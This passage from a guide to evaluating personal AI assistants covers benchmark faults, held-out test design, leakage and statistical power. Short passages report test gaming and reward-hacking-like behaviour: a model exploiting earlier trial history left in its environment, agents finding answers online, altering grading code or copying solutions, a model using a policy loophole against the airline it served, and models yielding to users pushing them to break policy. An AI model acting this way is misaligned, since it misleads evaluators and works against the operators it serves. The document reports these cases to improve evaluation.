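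These formulas assume that the trials don't affect one another. Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage in some internal tests by examining the history of earlier trials, which the team had left in the environment. An assistant with memory may also remember from the first trial that Ruth's father already has a ticket, so the evaluator has to restore its memory, as well as the calendar and the booking system, before each new trial.

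### When the test is at fault

A poor score can also come from the test. Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which greatly understated its ability, and its score later rose to 95%. On Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard, *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* reports 42.2% with the benchmark's original harness, and *Claude Opus 4.5* reports 77.8% with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, at about half the cost. The change of harness therefore accounted for roughly 36 points of the rise, and the remaining 17 or so came mainly from corrections to the grading. The benchmark's developers spent three days validating the results before announcing that *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

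Sometimes it is unclear whether the test or the assistant is wrong. In a task from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, a customer wants to change a basic economy flight, which the airline's policy forbids. The correct response, according to the answer key, was to refuse. But the policy did allow a change of cabin, so Opus 4.5 upgraded the ticket first and then changed the flight. It failed the test, although Anthropic says the model found a better solution for the user.

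Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.5: Model Card, Alignment and Safety* quotes Anthropic's finding that the behaviour disappeared when the policy stated that it was meant to prevent every way of changing a ticket. If the airline is happy to sell upgrades, the answer key was wrong, but if it wants these tickets to be unchangeable, the assistant used a loophole against the interests of the company it was working for. The task's author had not decided which was the case, so neither a pass nor a fail was a fair grade.

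Faults like these can affect much of a benchmark. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found faults in 25 of the 50 airline tasks in the original τ-bench. In nine, the answer key conflicted with the airline's policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions for the simulated user, and eight had errors in the database, tools or grading. Leaving these tasks out raised the average pass^5 of 13 models from 20.8% to 40.0%.

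The models must therefore have averaged only 1.6% on the faulty half. Some of the faulty tasks might still be hard after repair, so Kirgis and colleagues go too far in concluding that the benchmark had hidden nearly half of the models' ability. The faults themselves seem well established, since Amazon researchers had separately flagged 24 tasks, 20 of which were among the faulty ones.

To help find suspect tasks, Kirgis and colleagues looked for ones that almost no agent passed, or that stronger agents failed relatively more often than weaker ones. They then had two LLM judges look for faults. GPT-5 found 23 of the 25 faulty tasks but also flagged 12 sound ones, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 24 and flagged 9 sound ones. LLM judges can evidently shortlist tasks for review, but a person has to decide which are faulty.

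### High scores without the ability

Faulty tests can also make an assistant look too good. Kirgis and colleagues list cases in which agents found a benchmark's answers online or altered the code that graded them. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, set out what an auditor has to show before calling a score misleading. The test must have left a shortcut open, the shortcut must have affected the result, and the grader must have given credit for it. An agent that opens a hidden file but makes no use of it has not inflated its score. The size of the distortion is

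G = score with the shortcut − score without it.

Shao and colleagues audited 2,385 transcripts from 15 benchmarks. The share with misleading scores ranged from zero to 67% across the benchmarks, but these figures can't be taken as rates for whole benchmarks, because five of the samples contained only transcripts that already looked suspicious. The highest share came from a set of science problems, where agents often copied solutions from the source papers instead of deriving them as required. Runs that closely matched a paper had an average score of 0.850, compared with 0.403 for the others, a difference of about 0.45.

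If an assistant were asked to find a known result, copying it from a paper would be good work. Copying is misleading here only because the benchmark is meant to measure something else.

An agent can get a misleading score without trying to cheat. The largest gap, 1.00, came from a grader that gave full marks to an empty submission. Ruth's scenario could easily have the same fault, because a check that no room costs more than £140 will pass an assistant that books no room. Submitting an empty result to every grader is a quick way to find such errors. The evaluator should also keep the graders and the hidden parts of each scenario on a machine that the assistant can't reach.

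### Reading transcripts

People found most of these faults by reading the transcripts. Anthropic's staff read them regularly and don't take scores at face value until someone has done so. When a trial fails, it should be clear what the assistant got wrong. Passing trials need reading too, since a correct final state can hide a forbidden action or a lucky guess.

Transcripts also show differences between models that don't appear in the scores. In 13 of the sound airline tasks, the simulated user presses the assistant to break the airline's policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in. An airline choosing between them would care about that, because real customers will push for exceptions more often than the benchmark's users do.

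Nobody can read thousands of transcripts closely, so Kirgis and colleagues recommend a procedure for using LLM judges. Applied to Ruth's assistant, it might go like this:

1. Choose one thing to look for, such as payments made before she approved them.
2. Make sure the logs contain everything needed to recognise it, including the assistant's instructions and the results of its tool calls.
3. Read some transcripts, write a precise rule for what counts, and have an LLM judge apply it to the rest.
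4. Compare the judge's labels with people's labels on transcripts that played no part in writing the rule.
5. Count how often the behaviour occurs in passed and failed trials. A shortcut that occurs only in failed trials can't have inflated the score.

How accurate the judge needs to be depends on its purpose. If it is looking for rare disasters, such as a deleted calendar, it should flag anything doubtful, because a person can check a handful of false alarms. If it is used to estimate how much a habit affects success, false alarms matter as much as misses.

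### Small tests that show what changed

Reading transcripts is a slow way to find out why a score has moved. In *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, Google engineers Mullen and Gunderman (2026) say that developers often run a large benchmark, see the composite score shift by a few points and have no idea why. The engineers recommend adding small behavioural tests that each check one observable action. For a coding agent, a test might check whether it asks a question when the request is vague, or runs the validator after editing a build file.

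The invented figures below show how this could work for Ruth's trip.

| Test | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| **Whole trip booked correctly** | **62%** | **54%** |
| Opens the calendar before choosing a train | 97% | 98% |
| Compares the card's expiry date with the travel date | 91% | 48% |
| Asks whether her father needs a ticket | 83% | 85% |
| Reads the booking record before telling her it is done | 95% | 94% |

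The overall 8-point drop could have many explanations, but the small tests point to the discount card. If the new version also has a shorter prompt, the team can restore the old wording and run both tests again to see whether the shorter prompt caused the drop. Mullen and Gunderman advise running such tests in batches and tracking pass rates over time, because a single run is too noisy to justify blocking a change.

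Behavioural tests check the steps an assistant takes, so they can become too rigid, as Anthropic warns. A later version of the assistant might ask the rail company's system whether the card is valid instead of comparing the dates. It would fail the behavioural test but still buy the right ticket. If a behavioural score falls while the whole-trip score holds steady, the team should read a few transcripts before changing the assistant, because the test may need to change instead.

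## Holding back users, scenarios and graders

If the team restores the old wording about discount cards, the assistant will probably book Ruth's trip correctly again. But the team still won't know whether the assistant would notice that somebody else's museum pass has expired. To find out, it needs scenarios that it didn't use to diagnose or repair the fault.

The development set is the part of a suite whose transcripts developers read while they change the assistant to raise its score. The held-out set consists of users, scenarios or graders that the team keeps out of development and uses only to check a claimed gain. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026), which examines the evidence behind claims of self-improving AI, likewise separates the development score used for selection from an audit of the resulting claim.

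### Why a random split fails

The usual method in machine learning is to set aside a random share of the cases, perhaps a fifth. This works when the cases are unrelated, but scenarios about the same user are related. Suppose a suite has 60 users with ten scenarios each, and every scenario has a one-in-five chance of being held out. The chance that all ten of a user's scenarios stay in the development set is 0.8^10, or about 11%. The other 89% of users will have scenarios in both sets, and practically every held-out scenario will belong to a user whose other scenarios the developers have studied. If they taught the assistant to handle one user's change of job, that work will also raise its score on the held-out scenarios about that user.

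Users can also resemble each other in less obvious ways. A persona template might give everyone one allergy, one change of budget and one elderly relative, and an assistant tuned on half of these users would learn to expect an elderly relative in the other half. Several users might share a hidden rule, such as "never book anything non-refundable", and twins share nearly everything.

The evaluator should keep all scenarios that share a user, a pair of twins or a hidden rule on the same side of the split. If one template produced every user, its patterns will appear on both sides of any split, so the held-out users have to come from another source.

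### What each split tests

Different splits support different claims.

| What the team holds back | Claim it can test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Users | The gain reaches people the developers haven't studied | Ruth and her twin, with all their scenarios |
| Domains | The gain reaches other kinds of task | Tune on travel and food, check on home repairs |
| Later dates | The assistant copes as users' lives change | Tune on events up to June, check on July onwards |
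| Kinds of hidden goal | The assistant can find needs that were on nobody's list | Tune on diets and budgets, check on access needs |
| Simulated users | The gain doesn't depend on how one model plays the user | A simulator from another model family |
| Judges and rubrics | The gain doesn't depend on one grader's taste | Another judge, with criteria by another writer |

APM's randomly drawn preference mappings are an extreme way of holding back hidden goals.

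Evaluators can easily claim more than a split supports. *Reconstruct, Practice, Go Real* (2026) describes a system for embodied agents that rewrote its own code over 15 rounds. The researchers froze every version before opening their held-out set, then ran each one on 22 tasks from ten new starting positions. Development had used the same 22 tasks, so the result shows that the gains carry over to new starting positions, but not whether they carry over to new tasks.

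For personalisation, the most important split is testing on new users, who are not in the training data. In the news-sorting experiment described earlier, a user's own history helped more than a similar user's, but this advantage nearly vanished for new users.

Holding everything back at once makes a disappointing result hard to explain, so it is better to change one thing at a time, starting with the change that takes the least work. Suppose a new version of the assistant gains 8 points on the development set and 7 on new users with the usual simulator and judge. A held-out judge can regrade the same transcripts without new trials. If the gain falls to 2 points, the developers have probably been tuning to what the first judge scores highly. Changing the simulated user comes last because it requires new conversations.

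### A method that did not transfer to new users

Byrne, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Space Meta-Learning Does Not Transfer Across Users*, used a split by user to test a method of personalisation. They took two tasks from LaMP, a public benchmark in which a model predicts a particular person's choices. One is to say which of 15 categories the person would give a news article, and the other is to predict their star rating for a product. A Qwen model summarised each user's past choices as a short persona and answered with the persona in its prompt. The researchers tried to improve the instructions for writing personas:

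1. The model followed handwritten instructions to write personas for a few of 40 training users, then answered questions about those users.
2. It saw its mistakes and rewrote the instructions.
3. If the new instructions did no worse on those users, the researchers scored them on 30 validation users.
4. They froze the instructions with the best validation score and applied them to 200 test users, none of whom had appeared before.

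| Method, on the 200 test users | News categories (accuracy) | Star ratings (average error) |
|---|---|---|
| No information about the user | 64.5% | 0.500 |
| Persona, handwritten instructions | 77.5% | 0.400 |
| Persona, improved instructions | 76.5% | 0.425 |
| Twenty of the user's past choices in the prompt | 79.0% | 0.250 |

The "improved" instructions were no better than the original ones. The study used one question per test user, so a small effect is still possible, and the true difference on news could be anywhere from 6.5 points worse to 4.5 points better. But the validation scores didn't show the problem. The improved instructions scored 84.6% on the validation users, and the variant with the highest validation score, 87.2%, scored only 75.5% on the test users.

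Across nine variants, validation scores on the news task averaged about 9 points above test scores. Overfitting may explain only part of this gap, because the validation questions came from the users' past choices, while the test questions were the benchmark's official ones. The handwritten instructions, which nobody had tuned, also did worse on the test users.

Byrne and colleagues blame the score they were optimising. When they gave the validation users personas built from strangers' histories, accuracy on the news task fell only from 83.3% to 80.0%, which could be chance. They conclude that the score could not distinguish real adaptation to a user from better wording in general. That conclusion is too strong for a comparison of 30 users with two questions each. Among the 200 test users, a persona built from a stranger's history scored 66.5%, far below the personas built from users' own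 histories, so the validation set was probably too small to show a difference that existed. Either way, a team can swap histories in the set it plans to tune against before it starts tuning. If the score hardly drops, it is a poor guide to better personalisation.

### Leakage through training data

A split also fails if the model has seen the held-out cases in training. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) simulated this with recommendation benchmarks in *Benchmark Leakage Trap*. They tuned a small open model on 10% of a benchmark, including some of its test cases, and built the same recommender system on the tuned model and on the original. They measured AUC, the chance that the system ranks something a user liked above something the user didn't, so random guessing scores 0.5.

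Most of the apparent improvement from leakage came from memorisation. On MovieLens-1M, a set of film ratings, leakage raised AUC by 29.3%, to 0.96, for cases the model had seen and by 2.6%, to 0.76, for unseen cases. On book ratings, the increases were 11.1% and 1.0%.

When the researchers mixed the leaked cases with six times as much data from other fields, such as news and sports goods, some scores rose and others fell. On the book ratings, one system had led another by 0.82 to 0.72, but afterwards it trailed by 0.75 to 0.77. Tuning on unrelated data is a different problem from leakage, and real training data would contain a benchmark in a much more diluted form. The size of these effects is a poor guide to current assistants, but the comparison of seen and unseen cases is worth copying. If a new model improves far more on published scenarios than on newly written ones of the same kind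 and difficulty, leakage is a likely reason.

A company that trains models on its users' conversations could also train on the personal histories of people in its held-out set, so it has to exclude those people from the training data as well. Putting a unique random string in every scenario file also helps, because the team can then search the training data for copies.

### Leakage through repeated looking

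Developers can also overfit to cases that no model has ever seen, simply by checking their scores too often. Suppose a team tries 50 changes to the assistant, none of which has any real effect, and measures each with a standard error of 2 points. The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in a measurement. Most of the measured gains will lie within a few points of zero, but the team keeps the largest. The largest of 50 independent draws from a normal distribution (the bell curve) is on average 2.25 standard errors above the mean, so the chosen change will look about

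2.25 × 2 = 4.5 points better.

Trying four changes instead of 16 would reduce the imaginary gain here only from 3.5 points to 2.1. These figures use the multipliers in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026), which are 1.77 for 16 changes and 1.03 for four.

The calculation assumes that the 50 errors are independent, but they are partly shared because the team compares every change with the same old version on the same scenarios. If the old version scored low by chance, all 50 changes look better, and this shared error gives none of them an advantage over the others. In Hu and Tang's experiments, where models rewrote their own instructions, 44% to 60% of the error variance was specific to each candidate. The same proportions here would reduce the 4.5 points to between 3.0 and 3.5.

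Keeping a test secret does not stop its top score from being inflated, because the inflation comes from choosing the highest of many noisy scores. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated that this adds between 0.09 and 3.86 points to the top scores on 14 public benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs with 500 tasks and 173 entries, the two leaders' 79.2% was probably about 0.9 points too high. That is slightly more than the median gain of 0.8 points across the 13 times the record rose in 2025. A private leaderboard with as many entries and as few tasks would have the same problem.

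A team that picks a winner once can correct for that choice by scoring the winner again on fresh cases. If the change does nothing, its expected gain on those cases is zero. But if the team uses the second result to decide what to try next, the fresh cases become part of development too.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows how using held-out data to choose a predictor can inflate its measured accuracy. The experiment used 20,000 records, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so nothing could predict the label better than a coin toss. Half the records served as a training set and half as a held-out set. A simulated analyst picked 500 attributes that seemed to predict the label in both halves and combined them into one predictor. Its accuracy on the held-out half was over 63%, although its true accuracy was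 50%.

### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

Two remedies from 2015 let developers use a held-out set many times by limiting what they learn from it. Dwork and colleagues call their version Thresholdout. The developers see everything in the development set, but only a program can read the held-out set. It works like this:

1. The team sets a threshold, such as 4 points, and a budget of corrections.
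2. For each new version, the program compares the average scores on the two sets.
3. If the difference is below the threshold, after the program has added a little random noise, it returns only the development score. The developers learn that the two scores roughly agree.
4. If the difference is larger, the program returns the held-out score with some noise and takes one correction off the budget.
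5. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

For a version that scores 72 on the development set and 70 on the held-out set, the procedure would usually report 72. For one that scores 80 and 71, it would report roughly 71 and use up one correction. In the coin-toss experiment, this procedure prevented the false 63%.

The mathematical guarantee assumes that the held-out cases are independent draws from the population of interest, and that developers learn about them only through the program. The formula in the proof also requires about five million held-out cases to answer 50 questions to within 5 points, with 95% confidence and a budget of one correction. Dwork and colleagues say that these settings are not meant for direct use, and their method worked in an experiment with 10,000 held-out cases. But a suite of assistant scenarios may have a few hundred, and a threshold of 4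 points could hide most of the gains a team cares about.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, solve a narrower problem, which is to keep an accurate record of the best score so far. Their method was designed for competitions such as those on Kaggle, where teams submit predictions again and again:

1. The organiser chooses a step, such as 3 points.
2. A team submits a version, and the organiser scores it on the held-out set.
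3. If the score beats the team's previous best by more than the step, the organiser releases it, rounded to a multiple of the step.
4. Otherwise the organiser repeats the previous best.

If the best score so far is 60, a version that scores 62 is reported as 60, and one that scores 64 is reported as 63. The developers never see small fluctuations, so they can't learn from them. In a second form of the method, the step is one standard error of the difference between the two versions, calculated case by case, so nobody has to choose it.

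Blum and Hardt used the Ladder to rescore 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition and got almost the same ranking as Kaggle had. They also simulated an attack in which somebody submits random answers, keeps those that happen to score well and combines them by majority vote. The ordinary leaderboard soon showed a large false gain, while the Ladder showed only a small one.

The Ladder also assumes that cases are independent and that each competitor has one account. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the amount of data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Five groups in a company that each submit versions and share their results count as five accounts. A released score can still be due to luck, since a useless change has roughly a one-in-six chance of beating the old version by at least one standard error.

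Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, go further and tell the developer only whether the new version is accepted. Their method, REUSE, counts the cases that only the new version gets right and those that only the old one gets right. It requires stronger evidence as the rounds and acceptances add up, to allow for everything a developer could have learned from earlier decisions.

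The researchers tested REUSE on a model that proposed up to eight changes to a forest-cover classifier in each of 200 rounds. With 2,000 evaluation cases, always keeping the best-looking change led to 75 false gains in 30 runs, while REUSE accepted none. The final classifiers were about equally good. With fewer cases, REUSE has little power to detect real gains. If a suite has 200 scenarios and the two versions get different results on a fifth of them, even the first change would need a true gain of about 10 points to have a good chance of acceptance, by the researchers' formula.

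All three methods treat scenarios as independent, so ten scenarios about Ruth give less protection than ten about different people. It makes sense for most assistant teams to follow just the principle behind these methods and reveal as little as possible, as rarely as possible.

### Who may look, and how often

One person outside the development team should keep the held-out set, run the tests and read the transcripts, because held-out scenarios can have faulty graders too. Developers see only one overall score, or a pass or fail against a margin agreed beforehand. If a developer has to see a scenario to understand a failure, that scenario moves permanently to the development set.

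The same applies when AI agents do the development work. In the system described in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), the software divides the cases once at the start, shows the agents only the development cases and computes a single pass rate on the rest. On its largest suite, one round of changes raised the development score by 11.1 points and the held-out score by 10.5. The held-out set had 19 cases, so 10.5 points is a net gain of only two cases, though the paper treats the result as good evidence of a general gain. On the smaller suites, with four to eight held-out cases, a single case changed the score by 12 to 25 points.

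A look occurs whenever someone who makes decisions about the assistant sees a held-out result. One look per release is a reasonable allowance. The team chooses one candidate using the development set and tests only that candidate on the held-out set. If it tests five equally good candidates there and picks the best, it will overstate the winner's score by about 2.3 points, assuming independent errors of 2 points each. It will then need a second untouched set to report an unbiased score. If a candidate fails and is tested again after repairs, that counts as two looks. The keeper of the held-out set should log every look and publish the number of looks beside the score.

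### Refreshing the set without losing the trend

The team should replace a held-out set after using it an agreed number of times, say four, or sooner if the scenarios leak, their dates and prices become outdated, or the assistant passes nearly all of them. The team can then add the old set to the development set.

It is best to write several editions at once. With 120 users, a team might randomly assign 60 to development and 30 to each of two held-out editions, keeping each user's scenarios together. The second held-out edition stays sealed until repeated use makes the first unreliable. Since the users come from the same pool, the two held-out editions should be about equally hard, though with 30 users each they will differ somewhat by chance.

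Scores on a new edition can't be compared with scores on the old one unless something connects the two. The safest way to connect them is to run the previous version of the assistant on the new edition too, so that both versions are tested on the same scenarios. The team can then add up the gains. If version B beat A by 6 points on the first edition, and C beats B by 4 on the second, C is about 10 points ahead of A. The uncertainty grows with each gain added. If each gain has a standard error of 2 points and the errors are independent, the total has a standard error of about 2.8 points.

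If the old and new editions differ in difficulty, the team can run several versions of the assistant on both and use the results to convert scores. For example, one point on the new edition might equal 1.2 points on the old one.

| Version | Old edition | New edition |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 50 |
| B | 66 | 55 |
| C | 72 | 60 |
| D | 78 (converted) | 65 |

Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) used a similar method in *PACE* to predict models' scores on four expensive agent benchmarks from cheap test questions. They fitted an equation to models with known scores on both, and its predictions for models left out of the fit were off by less than 4 points on average. That error is tolerable in a chart covering several years, but it could exceed the gain from a single release. Any claim about one release should therefore compare versions tested on the same edition.

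Linking also requires the team to keep old versions of the assistant usable, along with their harness, simulated users and judges. When a judge model is no longer available, its successor has to regrade stored transcripts from both the old and new versions of the assistant.

### Consent and deletion

Real user histories are harder to keep than invented ones because their use requires consent. Someone who agreed to a three-week study has not necessarily agreed to years of testing, to training new models on their messages, or to sharing those messages with another company's judge model. The consent form should name each of these uses, and the team should ask again before adding another. Publishing a history is a separate decision because the team can't retrieve copies that others have downloaded.

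People may also withdraw, and European data protection law often gives them a right to have their data erased. The team then has to delete the history, the scenarios built from it and any transcripts that quote it. Losing these users can distort the trend. Suppose the old version scored 60% with 50 held-out users, ten of them withdraw, and the new version scores 64% with the other 40. If the old version had scored 63% with those 40, the real gain is 1 point instead of 4. The team should recalculate both scores for the people who remain.

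Withdrawals are also unlikely to be random. People whose chats mention health or money troubles may have more reason to leave, and they are among the users for whom a personal assistant's mistakes matter most. Invented users can fill some of the gaps, provided the team reports results for them separately. Recruiting a few new people for each edition keeps the number of real users from shrinking, and their consent can cover the uses the team then plans.

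## How many users and trials are needed to see a gain

Suppose the old version of an assistant passes 240 of 400 held-out scenarios and the new version passes 264, a gain of 6 percentage points. Because the scenarios were held out, the gain is not overfitting, but it could still be luck. Another 400 scenarios, or another run of the same ones, would have given a different figure.

Much of the current practice for judging such gains comes from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), which applies standard methods from other experimental sciences to language models. Miller treats the scenarios in a test as a random sample from a much larger population and asks how much the result would change with a different sample.

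### Where the noise comes from

| Source of noise | How it could change a result | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Somebody else in Ruth's place might have simpler needs | More users |
| Scenarios | Her concert might be in a city with more step-free hotels | More scenarios |
| The assistant | It checks her discount card in one trial and forgets in the next | More trials |
| The simulated user | It mentions her father's ticket too early | More trials, several simulators |
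| The judge | Another judge would call the same hotel noisy | Several judges, checked against people |

An assistant's own randomness changes its score from run to run by more than many published comparisons allow for. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran twelve combinations of model, harness and settings ten times each on the 500 software repairs of SWE-bench Verified. The gap between a combination's best and worst runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. A new version that scores 2 or 3 points higher in one run may therefore be no better.

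Developers sometimes try to remove this randomness by setting the temperature to zero, which makes a model always pick its most likely next word. The runs still varied at temperature zero, and on one harness the change lowered the average score of the model DeepSWE-preview from 31.4% to 20.4%. Miller advises against changing the temperature to reduce randomness, since the team would then be testing a different assistant from the one its users get.

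Adding more scenarios does not reduce noise from the choice of judge. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three judge models grade 141 responses for safety. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, while the wording of the judges' prompts accounted for less than 0.5%. In Messing's safety and political examples, the usual error bars were 53% to 70% too small. As with simulated users, if a judge is equally strict with two versions, the strictness cancels out when a team compares them, but a preference for one version's style still biases the comparison.

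A null test compares the old version with itself. The difference should be about zero, so whatever difference appears gives a rough idea of the noise between runs. Kaplan (2026) ran this test in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, using two independent samples from an unchanged model. But a null test on fixed scenarios can't show how much the result depends on which users are in the suite. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Two models may differ clearly on the first measure but not on the second. A developer usually wants to know about the wider population, so the error bars have to include the uncertainty that comes from the choice of users and scenarios.

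### Comparing versions on the same scenarios

Both versions should attempt the same scenarios. Otherwise, the new version might score higher only because its scenarios were easier. Anthropic recommends a paired test, which subtracts the old version's score from the new version's on each scenario and so removes the effect of scenario difficulty.

Call the difference on scenario i dᵢ. With pass-or-fail grading, it is 1 if only the new version passes, −1 if only the old one does, and 0 if they agree. The average difference, d̄, is the gain. If there are n independent scenarios, the standard error of the gain is

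SE = s / √n, where s = √( Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² / (n − 1) ).

Here s is the standard deviation of the paired differences. Suppose the 400 results break down as follows.

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version passes** | 202 | 38 |
| **Old version fails** | 62 | 98 |

The two versions disagree on 100 of the 400 scenarios. The newer version alone succeeds on 62 of these and the older version alone on 38, so the gain is (62 − 38) / 400, or 6 percentage points. The per-scenario differences have a standard deviation of 0.50, so the standard error is 0.50 / √400, or 2.5 points. The 95% interval is 6 ± 1.96 × 2.5, or about 1 to 11 points. An analyst who ignored the pairing would get a standard error of 3.4 points and an interval from about −1 to 13, which includes zero.

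A standard deviation of 0.5 for the paired differences is a reasonable starting guess, and means that the versions disagree on about a quarter of the scenarios. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models on many benchmarks and found that the variance of the paired differences is usually close to p(1 − p), where p is a model's success rate. At a success rate of 60%, this gives a standard deviation of 0.49. Wang's data come from questions with right and wrong answers, so a team should replace the guess with its own figure after the first run.

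### Ten scenarios from one user

The calculation above assumes 400 independent scenarios, which they are not if they come from 40 users with ten scenarios each. For example, a new version that is better at noticing changed budgets may improve on most of one user's scenarios and none of another's. A tenth scenario about the same user then adds little information to the first nine.

The design effect measures how much this clustering increases the variance. With m scenarios per user and a within-user correlation of ρ, it is

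D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

The correlation here is between paired differences from the same user. If Ruth's scenarios are hard for both versions, taking the difference has already removed that shared difficulty. With ten scenarios per user and a correlation of 0.2, D is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so the 400 scenarios carry as much information as 143 independent ones. The standard error rises from 2.5 to 4.2 points, and the interval for the 6-point gain now runs from −2 to 14, so the team can no longer rule out that the new version is slightly worse.

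When every user has the same number of scenarios, the analyst can get the correct standard error by averaging each user's differences and applying the standard error formula to the 40 averages. Miller gives a clustered version of the formula for unequal numbers. On one reading test with several questions about each passage, the clustered standard error of a model's score was three times the ordinary one.

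The correlation between tasks from the same source varies widely. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a small model on school maths problems generated from templates. The standard deviation of the score between samples was 2.7 points when 100 problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten. The correlation within a template was 0.74, so a second problem from the same template added little information. On SWE-bench Verified, tasks from the same software project had a correlation of only 0.037. Taking 40 tasks from two projects instead of at random raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points.

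These correlations are for one model's score, and correlations for paired differences are often smaller. But even a tiny correlation matters when the clusters are large. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, examined neighbouring models on a leaderboard with 14 subjects of about 859 questions each. For one pair, a correlation of 0.036 raised the number of questions needed to confirm the gap from 432 to 13,621.

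A personal suite could fall anywhere in this range, and the 0.2 used here is only an assumption. Teams can estimate their own figure from earlier releases. Qiu recommends several problems from each of at least 15 sources, because smaller pilots gave much less reliable predictions.

### The smallest gain a test can detect

The power of a test is the chance that it will detect a true gain of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80% power while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no true difference. The true gain then has to be about 2.8 standard errors, which is 1.96 for the false-alarm rate plus 0.84 for the power:

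smallest detectable gain = 2.8 × s × √(D / n).

With s at 0.5 and the within-user correlation at 0.2, different designs give these results.

| Users | Scenarios per user | Total scenarios | Design effect | Smallest detectable gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 1.0 | 7.0 points |
| 200 | 2 | 400 | 1.2 | 7.7 points |
| 40 | 10 | 400 | 2.8 | 11.7 points |
| 40 | 20 | 800 | 4.8 | 10.9 points |
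| 80 | 10 | 800 | 2.8 | 8.3 points |

Spreading 400 scenarios over 200 users instead of 40 lowers the smallest gain the evaluation can reliably detect from about 12 points to about 8. Doubling the scenarios for the same 40 users hardly helps, and even an unlimited number would lower this threshold only to 9.9 points. The held-out editions suggested earlier, with 30 users and ten scenarios per user, would reliably detect only gains of 13.5 points or more.

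Turned round, the formula gives the number of scenarios for a chosen gain:

n = 7.85 × s² × D / (gain)².

To detect a 5-point gain, a team needs about 470 users with two scenarios each (940 scenarios) or 220 users with ten each (2,200 scenarios). The first design is plainly better for invented users, because the team writes and runs fewer scenarios. The second may cost less if each user is a real person who has to be recruited.

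Repeated trials also help, up to a point. In an example by Miller with 198 independent questions, running each version ten times on every question instead of once lowers the smallest detectable gain from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Unlimited runs would lower it only to 6.6, because the noise from the choice of questions remains. Wang found that randomness in the answers usually outweighs that noise in paired comparisons, so repeating trials is often worth the money when scenarios are expensive to write. The analyst should first average the trials of each scenario, because five trials of Ruth's trip are still one scenario about one user.

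### Two ways to plan too small a test

Many sample-size calculators assume that the two versions answer different questions. When both answer the same questions, users may try to correct for this by multiplying the calculator's answer by 1 minus the correlation between the versions' scores. Kotawala shows that for close comparisons this gives about half the sample size needed. The calculator's answer accounts for the noise in only one version's score, but the difference between the two scores contains noise from both.

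For success rates of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.3, an evaluation needs 1,028 scenarios. A standard textbook formula and two popular programs, G*Power and the R package pwr, give 515 if the mistaken correction is applied. A team that used 515 scenarios would have 51% power instead of the planned 80%. Kotawala doesn't establish how often evaluators make this mistake. The formula above avoids it because s already describes the difference.

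Other teams run whatever tasks they have. In *Consistency Is Not Correction*, Sethi (2026) studied methods that make a model check its answers, using 60 maths problems and 60 tasks in a simulated house. The exact version of the paired test counts only the tasks where the two methods get different results. If five tasks improve and none gets worse, the probability of a result this one-sided by chance is 6.25%, which misses the 5% standard. Six improvements with none worse would meet it, but six out of 60 is a gain of 10 percentage points. A method that truly fixed 5% of tasks would have passed this test only 7.9% of the time. Sethi calculates that 157 tasks would have raised that chance to 80%.

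That is far fewer than the 785 independent scenarios that the formula above requires for 5 points, because Sethi assumes that no task gets worse. A new version of an assistant usually breaks some things while fixing others, so most teams should plan for the larger number.

The model had also failed only four of the 60 maths problems, so a method that could only correct errors could not have produced a significant gain even if it had corrected all four. Teams can avoid running such a test by first counting the old version's failures, which takes a minute.

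Small tests also exaggerate the gains they detect. If a suite can only confirm measured gains of at least 10 points, it will confirm a true 5-point gain only when the measured gain is at least twice the real one.

### Users who lose

A test must be even larger to detect users who do worse when the average improves. Suppose 200 users have two scenarios each, and 30 of the users have access needs, as Ruth's father does. The other figures are the same as before.

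| Group | Users | Gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No access needs | 170 | 9 points | 3 to 15 |
| Access needs | 30 | −5 points | −19 to 9 |
| **All users** | **200** | **6.9 points** | **2 to 12** |

The overall gain is convincing, but the test is too small to tell whether users with access needs lost a lot, lost a little or gained. Detecting a 10-point loss in this group would take about 118 such users. The team can include more of them than their share of the population, provided it reweights the overall average afterwards.

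*When Personalization Harms* (2022) defines the gain for each group as the reduction in its expected error when a personalised prediction model replaces a generic one. *When Machine Learning Gets Personal* (2025) tests whether the group that benefits least still benefits. It also shows that the test becomes unreliable as the number of groups grows. Five yes-or-no attributes divide people into 32 groups, which would leave about six of these 200 users in each. A team should therefore predefine only two or three groups for which a loss would be serious, and recruit enough people for each.

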